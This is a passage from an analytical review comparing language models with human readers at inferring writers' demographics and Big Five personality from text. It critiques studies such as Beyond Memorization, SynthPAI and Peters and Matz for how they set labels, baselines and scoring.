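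Readers are much worse at judging age than gender, which leaves models more room to do better. In the 2016 study, guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by 8.6 years. A single reader was off by 7.3 years, and the average of nine readers by 6.1. In both studies people guessed too low for older users, and in the Dutch game this error began in the late twenties. Nguyen and colleagues point to research showing that people between 30 and 55 use the most standard language because of pressure at work, which makes their ages hard to tell apart. Even a perfect reader would make some of this error, because staying close to the average age when the clues are weak means guessing too low for the oldest writers and too high for the youngest. Players did guess too high for the youngest users.

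### Why beating readers does not point to prediction training

Researchers trained the 2011 classifier to link strings of characters to gender, using data from nearly 147,000 people whose gender they already knew. It beat almost all of the paid readers without any training in next-word prediction. So if a language model today beats similar readers at the same task, that result alone is no evidence that training on prediction gave it a special understanding of writers.

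A more telling difference between the two kinds of program is how much they depend on labelled examples of the task. Classifiers learn how one group of people writes on one website, and much of what they learn is useless elsewhere. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, trained classifiers on blogs and on online conversations, both labelled with the ages and genders that the writers had given. A classifier based on word counts guessed bloggers' gender with 76% accuracy after training on other bloggers, but with only 57% after training on conversations. When it was trained on blogs and tested on conversations, its accuracy was 51%, where chance was 50%. For bloggers' ages, no classifier trained on conversations did better than always guessing the most common age group.

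Chen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words before they trained it on the labels. After training on bloggers, it scored 79% on bloggers, hardly better than word counts. After training on conversations, it scored 69% on bloggers, 12 points above word counts. This suggests that learning to predict text may give a model information about writers that carries over to new settings. The evidence is weak, because RoBERTa is also far larger and more complex, and because it scored only 55% on conversations after training on blogs.

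### GPT-3.5 on dating profiles

General-purpose chat models can guess traits without thousands of labelled examples. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* gave GPT-3.5-turbo essays that users of the dating site OKCupid had written in 2012, about 300 words per person. For each of five traits, the researchers asked the model to choose from a short list of answers, such as male or female. They included a few worked examples, mainly so that the model would answer in one word. Most experiments used 300 profiles.

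The researchers scored the probability that the model gave to each possible answer as well as its first choice. Their measure was the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth, where the right answer counts as 1 and the others as 0:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to the answer − 1 if it is right, or 0 if it is wrong)²

The final score is the average over all the writers. A score of 0 is perfect, and 2 means complete confidence in a wrong answer every time. If a model gives "female" a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.02 when the writer is a woman and 1.62 when the writer is a man. If it gives each sex a probability of 0.5, it scores 0.5 either way. The baseline in the table uses only how common each answer is.

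| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The model inferred gender, education and ethnicity far better than the baseline. On age, it was right more often but had a slightly worse Brier score, which happens when a model assigns too much probability to its wrong answers. The figures for sexual orientation are inconsistent. If 93% of the writers share one orientation, a baseline that predicts each orientation in proportion to its frequency should score about 0.13, not the reported 0.29, so that row deserves little weight.

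The profiles had been online for years, so some may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. The researchers also tested the model on student essays too recent to have been included. Accuracy on gender was 80% on the essays, down from 90% in an earlier run on the profiles. The drop could have come from memorized profiles or from the change in task, since the students wrote on set topics and dating profiles are about the writer. Even if memorization explains the whole drop, 80% is well above chance. Leaving out profiles with words that give away the writer's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. The researchers did not run this check for the other traits, so some profiles may have stated the writer's education or ethnicity outright.

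The study has no human baseline. It prints several profiles and invites readers to write down their own guesses, but nobody collected the guesses. The model's 86% on gender is not directly comparable with the 75.7% that individual readers scored in the 2016 study, because those readers had 20 tweets on any subject, while the model had 300 words in which people described themselves to possible partners. Human readers might also reach 86% on such profiles.

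The study shows that a model can do this without a large set of labelled examples made for the task, so most of the skill must come from its earlier training. Prediction training is the most likely source, although GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training. Prediction training includes labels of a sort, because on many web pages people state their age and sex next to things they have written.

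### Newer models and longer records

Two more recent studies tested this ability in chat models, though neither had people guess from the same texts. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age group, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to infer the three traits from the rest.

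The researchers scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances how many members of a group the model finds against how many people it wrongly puts there. Llama scored 0.76 on gender, 0.51 on age group and 0.86 on country, well above simpler feature-based methods and always guessing the most common group. Country is easier to infer than it looks, because the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity but left in messages in other languages. Portuguese alone could give away many of the Brazilians.

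The model's errors followed stereotypes similar to those of human readers. It associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and current interests with youth. It mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistanis for people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons. It did not correctly judge the age of any user aged 45 or over. A model can therefore have a respectable average score and still fail almost completely on people who do not fit these stereotypes.

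Age and gender are harder to infer from a text after an AI has rewritten it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used texts by people who had filled in questionnaires about themselves. Classifiers trained on labelled examples scored an F1 of 0.69 on gender and 0.35 on age group, where chance was 0.50 and 0.24. After language models polished or rewrote the texts, the classifiers' F1 fell to 0.62 on gender and 0.26 on age, and they guessed that writers were older or male more often. Results on dating profiles from 2012 may not hold for people who now write with an AI's help.

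Age was also harder than gender to infer from transcribed speech. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models podcast transcripts and asked whether two speakers were of the same sex or in the same age group. The best model did somewhat better than chance on sex, but all the models stayed near chance on age. Other programs had assigned the labels by judging the speakers' voices. When three people listened to a sample of the recordings, their majority agreed with the age labels only 64% of the time, so even a model that inferred age well would have scored poorly.

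### Three exam answers

Current models are unlikely to have been trained on the three handwritten answers about happiness that Lee used. Students at an American community college wrote them in 2025 for an extra question in a biology exam. The 17-year-old boy wrote that happiness has many interpretations and that he was content but unsure whether he was happy. The 28-year-old woman listed a roof over her head, a full belly, a car and a phone. The 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for his ice hockey team.

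The table gives all six models' results for matching the answers to their writers and for estimating the 17-year-old's age without a list.

| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's age right without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
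| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

The three weakest models stated 73% to 88% confidence, but their accuracy was close to the one third expected by chance. Their errors had a pattern, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 each attributing the boy's formal, careful answer to the 28-year-old woman in 25 of 42 sessions. OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later, matched far more answers correctly, and its confidence was close to its accuracy.

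Lee attributes the errors to confusing how formally someone writes with how old they are. But formality usually does go with age, and Lee picked these texts because they are exceptions. A reader with accurate expectations about most people should misjudge such texts, just as most players misjudged the Dutch boy with the hearts. The low scores therefore don't show that the weak models would do badly on ordinary students. The 94% is also more impressive than it would be on typical texts, because Claude Fable 5 must have used something other than the usual link between formality and age.

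Scores depended on how Lee worded the question. When Lee introduced the answers as coming from "a community-college biology final", which was true, Claude Fable 5's score dropped from 94% to 69%. A neutral mention of a written survey made no difference. Lee suggests that the model treated the description of the setting as information about the people in it, but did not test this. Adding a sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84% and Claude Fable 5's to 100%, but did not change the scores of the three weakest models.

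In most conditions, Lee told the model the right answers after each matching session and asked why it had made its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. A model's account of its own reasoning is a poor guide to how well it judges. In their study of ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella based their list of four stereotypes partly on the model's stated reasons, which are weaker evidence than the pattern of its errors.

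The percentages describe only how consistently each model handles these three answers. The estimates without a list rest on as few as 18 sessions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31 for Claude Fable 5, so the difference between 33% and 26% isn't meaningful. The signed originals were later lost, so nobody can check the ages against them. No people did the task, so we don't know whether 94% is better than a teacher would do.

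In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave people and a model the same texts but asked them different questions. They showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight traits, including age, sex and location, an AI could infer from each. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite a text so that a model could no longer infer the trait, they succeeded in 28% of cases. However, a language model had written the texts in the role of invented people, and the researchers chose texts from which models could already infer a trait, which guaranteed the model's success. The participants also didn't have to guess the traits themselves, and someone who would correctly guess that a writer is about 25 may still doubt that a program could do it.

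## Reddit profiles: GPT-4 compared with human labellers

*Beyond Memorization* is the study most often cited as evidence that language models rival people at inferring traits. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 and eight other models on real Reddit profiles. The study covers eight traits, many more than the earlier comparisons on age and gender. But readers supplied the correct answers, which limits what the results can show. In the earlier comparisons, the answers mostly came from the writers themselves.

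### The PersonalReddit dataset

Staab and colleagues started from an archive of more than a billion Reddit posts from 2012 to early 2016. They kept comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as those for particular cities, new parents or nurses. GPT-4 suggested the forums, and a person pruned the list. This left about 1.6 million users. The researchers sampled from these at random to build PersonalReddit, a dataset of 520 profiles with 5,814 comments. The longest profiles were about four and a half pages.

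Two of the researchers then spent a week reading the profiles. They recorded whatever they could infer about each writer's sex, location, relationship status, age, education, occupation, income and place of birth. They saw the comments, the names of the forums, and a summary of what those forums suggested about the writer. They also rated each label from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for how certain they were.

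At difficulty level 1, the text states the fact, as in "I am 19 years old". At level 2, the text directly implies it. For example, a man who writes that he and his wife are expecting a second child is married. Level 3 takes some reasoning, such as working out an age from the number of years since high school. At levels 4 and 5, the labellers could search the web, for example to find out which city has a particular street corner.

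The labellers produced 1,184 labels, with 311 at level 1 and 561 at level 2, so nearly three-quarters needed little or no inference. Strictly speaking, the level 1 labels involve no attribute inference, because the text gives the answer. For the main test, the researchers kept the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about.

### GPT-4's scores

The models received the comments and their dates, but not the forum names, and had to give three ranked guesses for each trait. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Meta's openly available Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 66% with 70 billion.

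| Trait | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The overall score depends heavily on this mix of traits. Sex and relationship status, which had only two and four possible answers, account for 42% of the labels. GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time on the other six traits together. The low score on income is based on 40 cases, and GPT-4 often missed by one category, ranking "low income" above "no income". Its accuracy on income was 87% when it was allowed two guesses.

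The scoring was fairly strict. A guess of a single age had to fall within five years of the label, and "Ohio" did not count as correct if the label was "Cleveland, Ohio". When a free-text guess was worded differently from the label, GPT-4 itself judged whether the two meant the same thing, and a person checked the answers that still did not match.

GPT-4's training data might have included the same comments. To test whether the model had memorised them, the researchers gave it and several other models the first part of each of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced little except text that is common across the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. GPT-4 had therefore probably not memorised the comments, although the test does not rule out that it learned something about a few of the users during training.

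The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The next table covers the five traits the tool was meant to hide: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. The numbers of labels are derived from counts in the paper's appendix.

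| Difficulty level | Labels | Original comments | Anonymised comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Anonymisation reduced GPT-4's accuracy most on level 1, where the tool could delete the answer itself, and much less on level 3, where the clues are in dialect or in what the writer describes. GPT-4 evidently uses such clues. No human read the anonymised comments, so we don't know whether people would have done as well.

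GPT-4 was more accurate at level 4 than at level 3, which hints at an advantage in breadth of knowledge, but the difference comes from very few cases. It got 32 of the 38 level 4 cases right, about two more than it would have got at its level 3 accuracy.

The study's clearest result is that GPT-4 was faster and cheaper than the human labellers. The labellers took 112 hours, worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Part of the difference in speed is because GPT-4 worked on eight profiles at once. It needed 5 to 20 seconds per profile, so working on one at a time it would have been roughly 40 to 155 times as fast as the labellers. The labellers also had to rate every label, which GPT-4 did not.

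### Readers' labels as the truth

The labellers' answers were the standard, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with them, and no score could have shown that it was more accurate than they were. The forum names and web searches should have made the labels more accurate, but they also mean that some of GPT-4's misses may be cases where the comments alone didn't contain the answer.

A less obvious problem is that the test left out many of the cases people found hardest. The dataset has a label only where a reader was able to infer something, so GPT-4 could get no credit for telling the age of a writer whose age neither labeller could guess. The researchers also dropped the uncertain labels, which removed 8 of the 311 labels at level 1 but 31 of the 89 at levels 4 and 5. For sex, it removed 9 of the 12 labels at level 4. They had good reason to do this, because a hesitant reader is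 often wrong and a model should not have to match a bad guess. But a model with better judgement than people would stand out most on the cases that puzzle people.

In their introduction, Staab and colleagues say the models achieve "near-expert human performance", a fair reading of the results. Elsewhere they write that models sometimes surpass the labellers, but the main score cannot show this.

The study's closest equivalent to a human score comes from a check on its labels. A second labeller went over about a quarter of the dataset, and the two labellers agreed on 222 (90%) of the 246 labels that both were fairly certain about. Only seven of the disagreements were serious. The rest were differences such as "Boston" versus "Massachusetts". A human reader therefore matched the labels somewhat more often than GPT-4 did, but had an easier task, being able to see the forum names and skip an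 answer when unsure.

The 90% agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of how accurate they and GPT-4 were. Suppose that each labeller is right with probability h, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. They then agree only when both are right, so h × h = 0.90 and h is about 0.95. If the same assumptions hold for GPT-4, and it is right with probability m, it agrees with a label with probability h × m. Setting this equal to 0.855 gives an m of about 0.90, so on these assumptions GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time and the labellers about 95%.

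The weak point is the assumption that the labellers' errors are independent. Two readers with the same background, looking at the same forum names, will tend to make the same mistakes. Most players of the Dutch guessing game, for example, took the boy with the affectionate tweets for a girl. Two labellers who both made that mistake would have counted as agreeing, and a model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong. Adding similar labellers doesn't solve this, because they would share the error. The correct answer has to come from another source, such as a form the writer filled in.

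On the 222 labels that both labellers supported, GPT-4's first guess was right 92.7% of the time, well above its overall score. This suggests that some of its apparent errors came from faulty labels or profiles with no clear answer, although the disputed profiles may have been harder for everyone.

### Signs that GPT-4 saw more than the labellers

One part of the study suggests that a model did better than people. For 51 labels, the labellers recorded that they needed the name of a forum. For example, they might not have recognised two cross streets until they saw that the comment was posted in a forum for Portland. GPT-4 inferred many of these answers from the comments alone, without seeing the forum names. A forum name is also partly independent evidence of where someone lives, so these labels depend less on a reader's interpretation of the text than the others.

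The strength of this evidence depends on what the labellers would have guessed without the forum names. They had to tick the same box when the forum name confirmed a strong suspicion they already had. In those cases, a reader who had to guess from the text might also have been right. GPT-4 had to guess every time, while the labellers aimed to be reasonably sure. The 51 labels are also less than 5% of the total. They make it plausible that GPT-4 recognised some local references that the two labellers did not, which fits with its wider knowledge of places, but readers from those cities might have recognised them too.

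An appendix reports a test of GPT-4 on data that other people had labelled. The data came from a 2018 task in PAN, a yearly text-analysis competition, in which programs had to tell the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. Half the users were men and half were women. Staab and colleagues did not have the final test set, so they drew the same number of English-language users, 1,900, from the training data. GPT-4 had no training on the task and got 1,715 of them right, or 90%. The best entry in the competition, a specialised program trained on 3,000 labelled users, had scored 82.21%.

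The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though the two scores come from different users. By 2023, a general-purpose model could beat programs built for this task, on labels that did not depend on the researchers' own reading. But no people judged these users. In the 2016 study of Twitter users, the combined judgments of nine readers were right about gender 85.8% of the time, with only 20 tweets per user. With 100 tweets, they might well have come close to 90%.

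In a further appendix test, the researchers used census records of people living in New York who were born outside the United States. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about each person, such as area, income and citizenship, and asked it to guess another. It nearly matched a classifier trained on about 100,000 records when guessing place of birth, income and sex. The records contain no writing by the people they describe, so GPT-4 was relying on what it had learned about which traits tend to go together in a population. This must also help when a comment reveals one trait and the question is about another. Human readers know such patterns too, but few could give figures for them among New York's immigrants.

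### SynthPAI and its invented writers

Staab and colleagues did not release PersonalReddit because it contains personal information about real people. To give other researchers a dataset they could use, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created SynthPAI, which replaces the Reddit users with invented ones, and described it in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. SynthPAI has become a standard test. Wang and colleagues (2025) took the 32 texts for their survey from it and called it the only public dataset for inferring personal attributes.

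GPT-4 first wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight traits as PersonalReddit, and described how each person would probably write. A language model then played these people in simulated Reddit discussions, with instructions to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating the traits outright. It produced 7,823 comments in 103 discussions. GPT-4 labelled what a reader could infer from each comment, and a person reviewed and corrected the labels.

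The human labels, combined for each writer, matched the invented profile 83% of the time. The researchers then discarded every label that did not match and kept 1,110, so the remaining human labels are all correct by construction, as in PersonalReddit. GPT-4 scored 76% on the remaining cases. This figure is not comparable with the human 83%, which includes the cases the researchers later removed.

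Every writer in SynthPAI is invented and has a definite age and occupation, but a writer's age affects the text only through what a language model associates with people of that age. Suppose that most people who mention a certain video game are over 40, but that language models associate it with students. In a dataset like SynthPAI, the writers who mention the game will mostly be students. A second model with the same false association will get them right, while a person who knows who really plays the game will get them wrong. A high score therefore shows that a model shares another model's associations. Where those associations are accurate, the score is also evidence about real writers, but the dataset can't be used to check which ones are accurate.

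Invented writers are also probably more typical than real ones. A model that writes each comment to suit a profile is unlikely to produce someone like the boy in the Dutch game.

Yukhymenko and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that SynthPAI is realistic. For one, they showed 40 people a mixture of its comments and real Reddit comments, and the participants could tell which was which only 51.9% of the time. The participants couldn't check a comment against its author, so this result shows that individual comments look real, but not that they read like the work of the right kind of person.

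The second kind of evidence is that 18 models ranked in much the same order on SynthPAI as on PersonalReddit, though they scored about 10 points lower on SynthPAI. GPT-4 again came first, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close behind. So a model can do well even if it comes from a different company than the model that invented the writers, although all these models learned from much of the same web. The similar ranking makes SynthPAI useful for comparing models and for testing tools that protect privacy. It has the same flaw as PersonalReddit for comparing models with people, as well as the new one.

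### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not scored much higher on these tests, though the comparison is difficult because researchers select and score the answers differently. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, measured how well models infer traits before and after a program disguises the text. On undisguised SynthPAI comments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.5%. Both scores are below the 76% that GPT-4 achieved in 2024, more likely because the procedures differed than because the newer models are less capable.

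The same model scored much higher on the same dataset in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o used the method from *Beyond Memorization* and reached 88.7% on a smaller set of 700 SynthPAI labels. The researchers accepted any age range that contained the right age, and could count a country or region as correct for a city. The 18-point difference between 70.6% and 88.7% is larger than the gap between Llama-2's smallest and largest versions, so a difference of a few points between studies is very weak evidence about the models.

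Yan and colleagues also collected their own set of Reddit comments and labelled them by hand, following the procedure for PersonalReddit. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on these and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.9%. All the percentages they report for this set are multiples of one seventieth, which suggests it has only about 70 labels. With so few, a score could be ten points too high or too low by chance.

In one of their examples, a model fell back on stereotypes when the real clues were gone. The writer of a comment about James Bond films called himself "a bloke in Montreal", and the model guessed that he was male. After the program rewrote the comment in neutral terms, the model guessed female, citing an emotional connection with films and an expressive tone.

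Other recent studies also treat readers' judgement as the truth. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that collects a user's posts, infers personal details and revises the profile as it reads more. They ran it on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. Two of the researchers then assessed 1,000 of its inferences and accepted one only if both thought it correct. They accepted every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. These inferences convinced two careful readers, but the readers could have made the same mistakes as the model. The assessment also leaves out any details the system missed, because the readers checked only what it had proposed. Du and colleagues report that the system was more than 120 times as fast as human profilers and 50 times cheaper, a result similar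 to that of 2023.

Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, labelled the occupations of 383 Twitter users from their profile descriptions and tweets. As with PersonalReddit, the labellers had more information than the models, which were given only 50 tweets per user. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time when choosing among 18 broad occupational groups and 61.9% of the time among 38 narrower ones.

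What users have said about themselves elsewhere is a better source of truth. Tsaprazlis and colleagues mention RedDust, a collection that labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by finding statements in which they give their age, gender, profession or family status. A researcher can hide those statements and test a model on everything else the users wrote.

Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on PANDORA, a set of real Reddit histories whose labels come from "flair", the short tags that some users display next to their names. The researchers removed comments that directly disclosed a user's age or sex, and kept 208 users with 93,591 comments, an average of 450 each. GPT-4o was right about age and sex 92.1% of the time, and about sex alone 93.8% of the time. Seven of the histories were too long for it to process.

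These scores don't depend on a reader's opinion, and they come from real people. They are still hard to interpret. A wide enough age range could count as correct, and guessing "male" every time might also score well because Reddit has had many more male users than female ones. Khan and colleagues used a system for tracing the evidence and found that a typical inference relied on about 3% of a user's comments. When GPT-4o was given only those comments, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of comments chosen at random. Much of the task is therefore finding a few revealing remarks among hundreds. A model can read 450 comments without getting tired or skipping any, which would give it an advantage over most people even if it understood each remark no better than they did. The size of that advantage is unknown, because Khan and colleagues compared GPT-4o only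 with other programs.

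## Personality inferred from text by models, strangers and friends

Reddit flair can record a user's age or sex, but nothing comparable records how anxious or conscientious someone is. Psychologists measure such traits by asking people about themselves or by asking their friends and partners, so researchers score guesses about personality against these people's judgements.

### The Big Five and how questionnaires measure them

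The Big Five traits are the most widely accepted description of personality in psychology. Open people are imaginative and curious about ideas and art, conscientious people are thorough and organised, extraverted people are outgoing, agreeable people are warm and trusting, and neurotic people worry or get upset easily. People vary by degree on each trait rather than falling into distinct types.

A questionnaire lists statements such as "tends to be lazy" or "gets nervous easily", and people rate how well each one describes them, often from 1 to 5. The score for a trait is the average of the relevant ratings. Ratings are reversed for statements that describe the opposite of the trait, so agreeing with "tends to be lazy" lowers the score for conscientiousness. The questionnaires in the studies below have between 10 and 100 statements. A friend or partner can fill in the same questionnaire about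 the person.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Researchers usually report a judge's accuracy as the correlation between the judge's ratings and the questionnaire scores. They first express every score as its distance above or below the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). Then they multiply each person's two distances together and average the products:

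r = average of (judge's rating × self-report)

If ratings and self-reports rise and fall exactly together, r is 1, and if they are unrelated, r is 0. Rating everyone a point too high does not change r. This suits personality judgments because personality has no natural unit and the aim is mainly to put people in the right order. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls the ability to order people correctly "trait accuracy".

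If a judge's ratings of extraversion correlate with self-reports at 0.3, the judge will correctly place about 60 of 100 people above or below average, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. A correlation of 0.1 gives 53, 0.5 gives 67 and 0.7 gives 75. These figures assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, in which case the chance that they put a person on the same side of the average is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

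Even people's own answers to a personality questionnaire vary somewhat when they retake it. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023) cite a correlation of about 0.79 between people's scores on a 44-statement questionnaire and their scores two months later.

### The computer model that beat friends

The best-known evidence that computers judge personality better than people is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-statement questionnaire. The computer's judgements correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and their Facebook friends' judgements at 0.49. By the formula above, these correspond to about 69 and 66 right answers out of 100. According to Stanford's Graduate School of Business, only spouses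 came close to the computer.

The computer used the volunteers' Facebook Likes, which are clicks that show approval of a page, video or article, and none of their writing. The researchers had trained it on questionnaire scores, so it had learned which Likes go with which answers, while the friends had no such training. The result shows that people's Likes reveal a lot about how they describe themselves, but it is not evidence that learning to predict text makes a model a good judge of people.

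### GPT models reading Facebook posts

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested models that read text and had no special training for the task. They took 1,000 adult Facebook users who had completed a 100-statement questionnaire, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's 200 most recent status updates, which averaged 17 words. The models rated the updates in batches of 20, three times each, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

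| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 |

GPT-4's average correlation of 0.31 means it would be right about 60 times out of 100 when judging whether someone is above or below average on a trait. Models that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts and questionnaire scores averaged 0.37, so GPT-4 came fairly close without that training. Most of the correlations were near their maximum well before the models had read all 200 updates.

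Both models rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. In the questionnaires, women scored higher only on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models' ratings of conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism were further from the self-reports for men than for women. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for the older half of the users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. The older half must include many people in their twenties, since the average age in the sample was 24. The models ranked people about equally well within each sex and each age group. They therefore seem to misjudge group averages more than the differences between members of a group.

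For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a 10-statement questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.30 on average, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on par with human observers. But a correlation of 0.30 measured on 68 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.50. In the much larger 2015 sample, friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.49, well above GPT-4's 0.31. The short questionnaire also adds noise to the friends' ratings, while averaging three rounds removed some noise from the models' ratings.

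Newer models do not seem to do much better with the same kind of text. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports a test of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of users' Facebook posts. Even after the researchers averaged the estimates from both models and both years and corrected for noise in the questionnaire, the correlations between these estimates and users' questionnaire scores ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

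### Strangers given the same text

Comparing a model with strangers who read the same text is fairer than comparing it with friends, who know far more about a person than a model can learn from 200 status updates. Derner and colleagues made this comparison with 155 Czech adults and teenagers, who each wrote a job application, a holiday letter to a friend, a complaint and an apology. Two university graduates without a psychology degree learned about the Big Five and then rated the writer of every letter. GPT-3.5 rated the same letters on the same scales.

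Derner and colleagues report that the model outperformed the human raters on most measures. On extraversion, scored from 0 to 4, the two raters had root mean square errors of 1.42 and 1.30, and the model's was between 1.26 and 1.33, depending on the wording of the instructions. (This error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily.) But giving every writer the group's average score would have produced an error of only 1.03, and on all five traits its error would have been smaller than those of the model and both raters. Even the writers' partners, who filled in the full questionnaire about them, had a smaller error than this method only on extraversion.

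The model's errors were smaller than the raters' largely because its ratings stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Introverts wrote 168 of the letters, and the model recognised at most 13 of these as written by introverts, while the two raters recognised 57 and 32. The correlations, which do not improve just because ratings stay near the middle, were mostly below 0.2 or not statistically significant for both the model and the raters. The model did about as well as one rater and better than the other, but its correlations exceeded 0.2 only for certain traits in certain letters, such as extraversion in the apologies.

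Derner and colleagues found that the model tended to give flattering ratings, and suggest that training on human feedback may be the cause. Yet on the Facebook posts, the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rated users as less open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and more neurotic, than they rated themselves. The bias therefore depends at least partly on the text or the instructions. People applying for a job or apologising to a friend also have reason to sound agreeable and calm.

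Derner and colleagues cite earlier research that also found the task hard for strangers. Readers seldom judged agreeableness accurately, and the earlier researchers argued that nobody can accurately infer neuroticism from text in which writers don't talk about themselves.

*From Tasks to Traits* (2026), a study of the group exercises that employers use to assess job candidates, has a better human baseline. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read transcripts of short online discussions among 363 people and rated each speaker. Eight trained raters judged 100 of the transcripts, with four raters for each. The model's ratings correlated with trait tests at 0.20 for openness, 0.12 to 0.16 for extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and conscientiousness. For most traits, these correlations were higher than those for the averaged human ratings.

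Pooling several readers' guesses was enough to beat the classifiers on gender, but here a model did at least as well as four trained people together. The model's best correlation was only 0.20, which means about 56 right answers out of 100, and a correlation measured on 100 transcripts can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The study is evidence that a model can match trained strangers on a short transcript, but neither inferred much about personality from it.

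### Diaries and interviews

Models have done better when people talk freely about their own lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), people either said whatever came to mind or kept a daily video diary, and seven models scored the transcripts for the Big Five. The models' average ratings agreed with self-reports better than the individual models' ratings did. Wright and colleagues describe the agreement as comparable to or better than published benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-reports and other people's ratings of them.

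*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, presents the findings as showing that AI judges personality as well as or better than friends and family. It later explains that the researchers did not test this. The benchmarks came from other studies, in which friends and relatives judged different people, so a difference between their scores and the AI's could come from the sample or the questionnaire.

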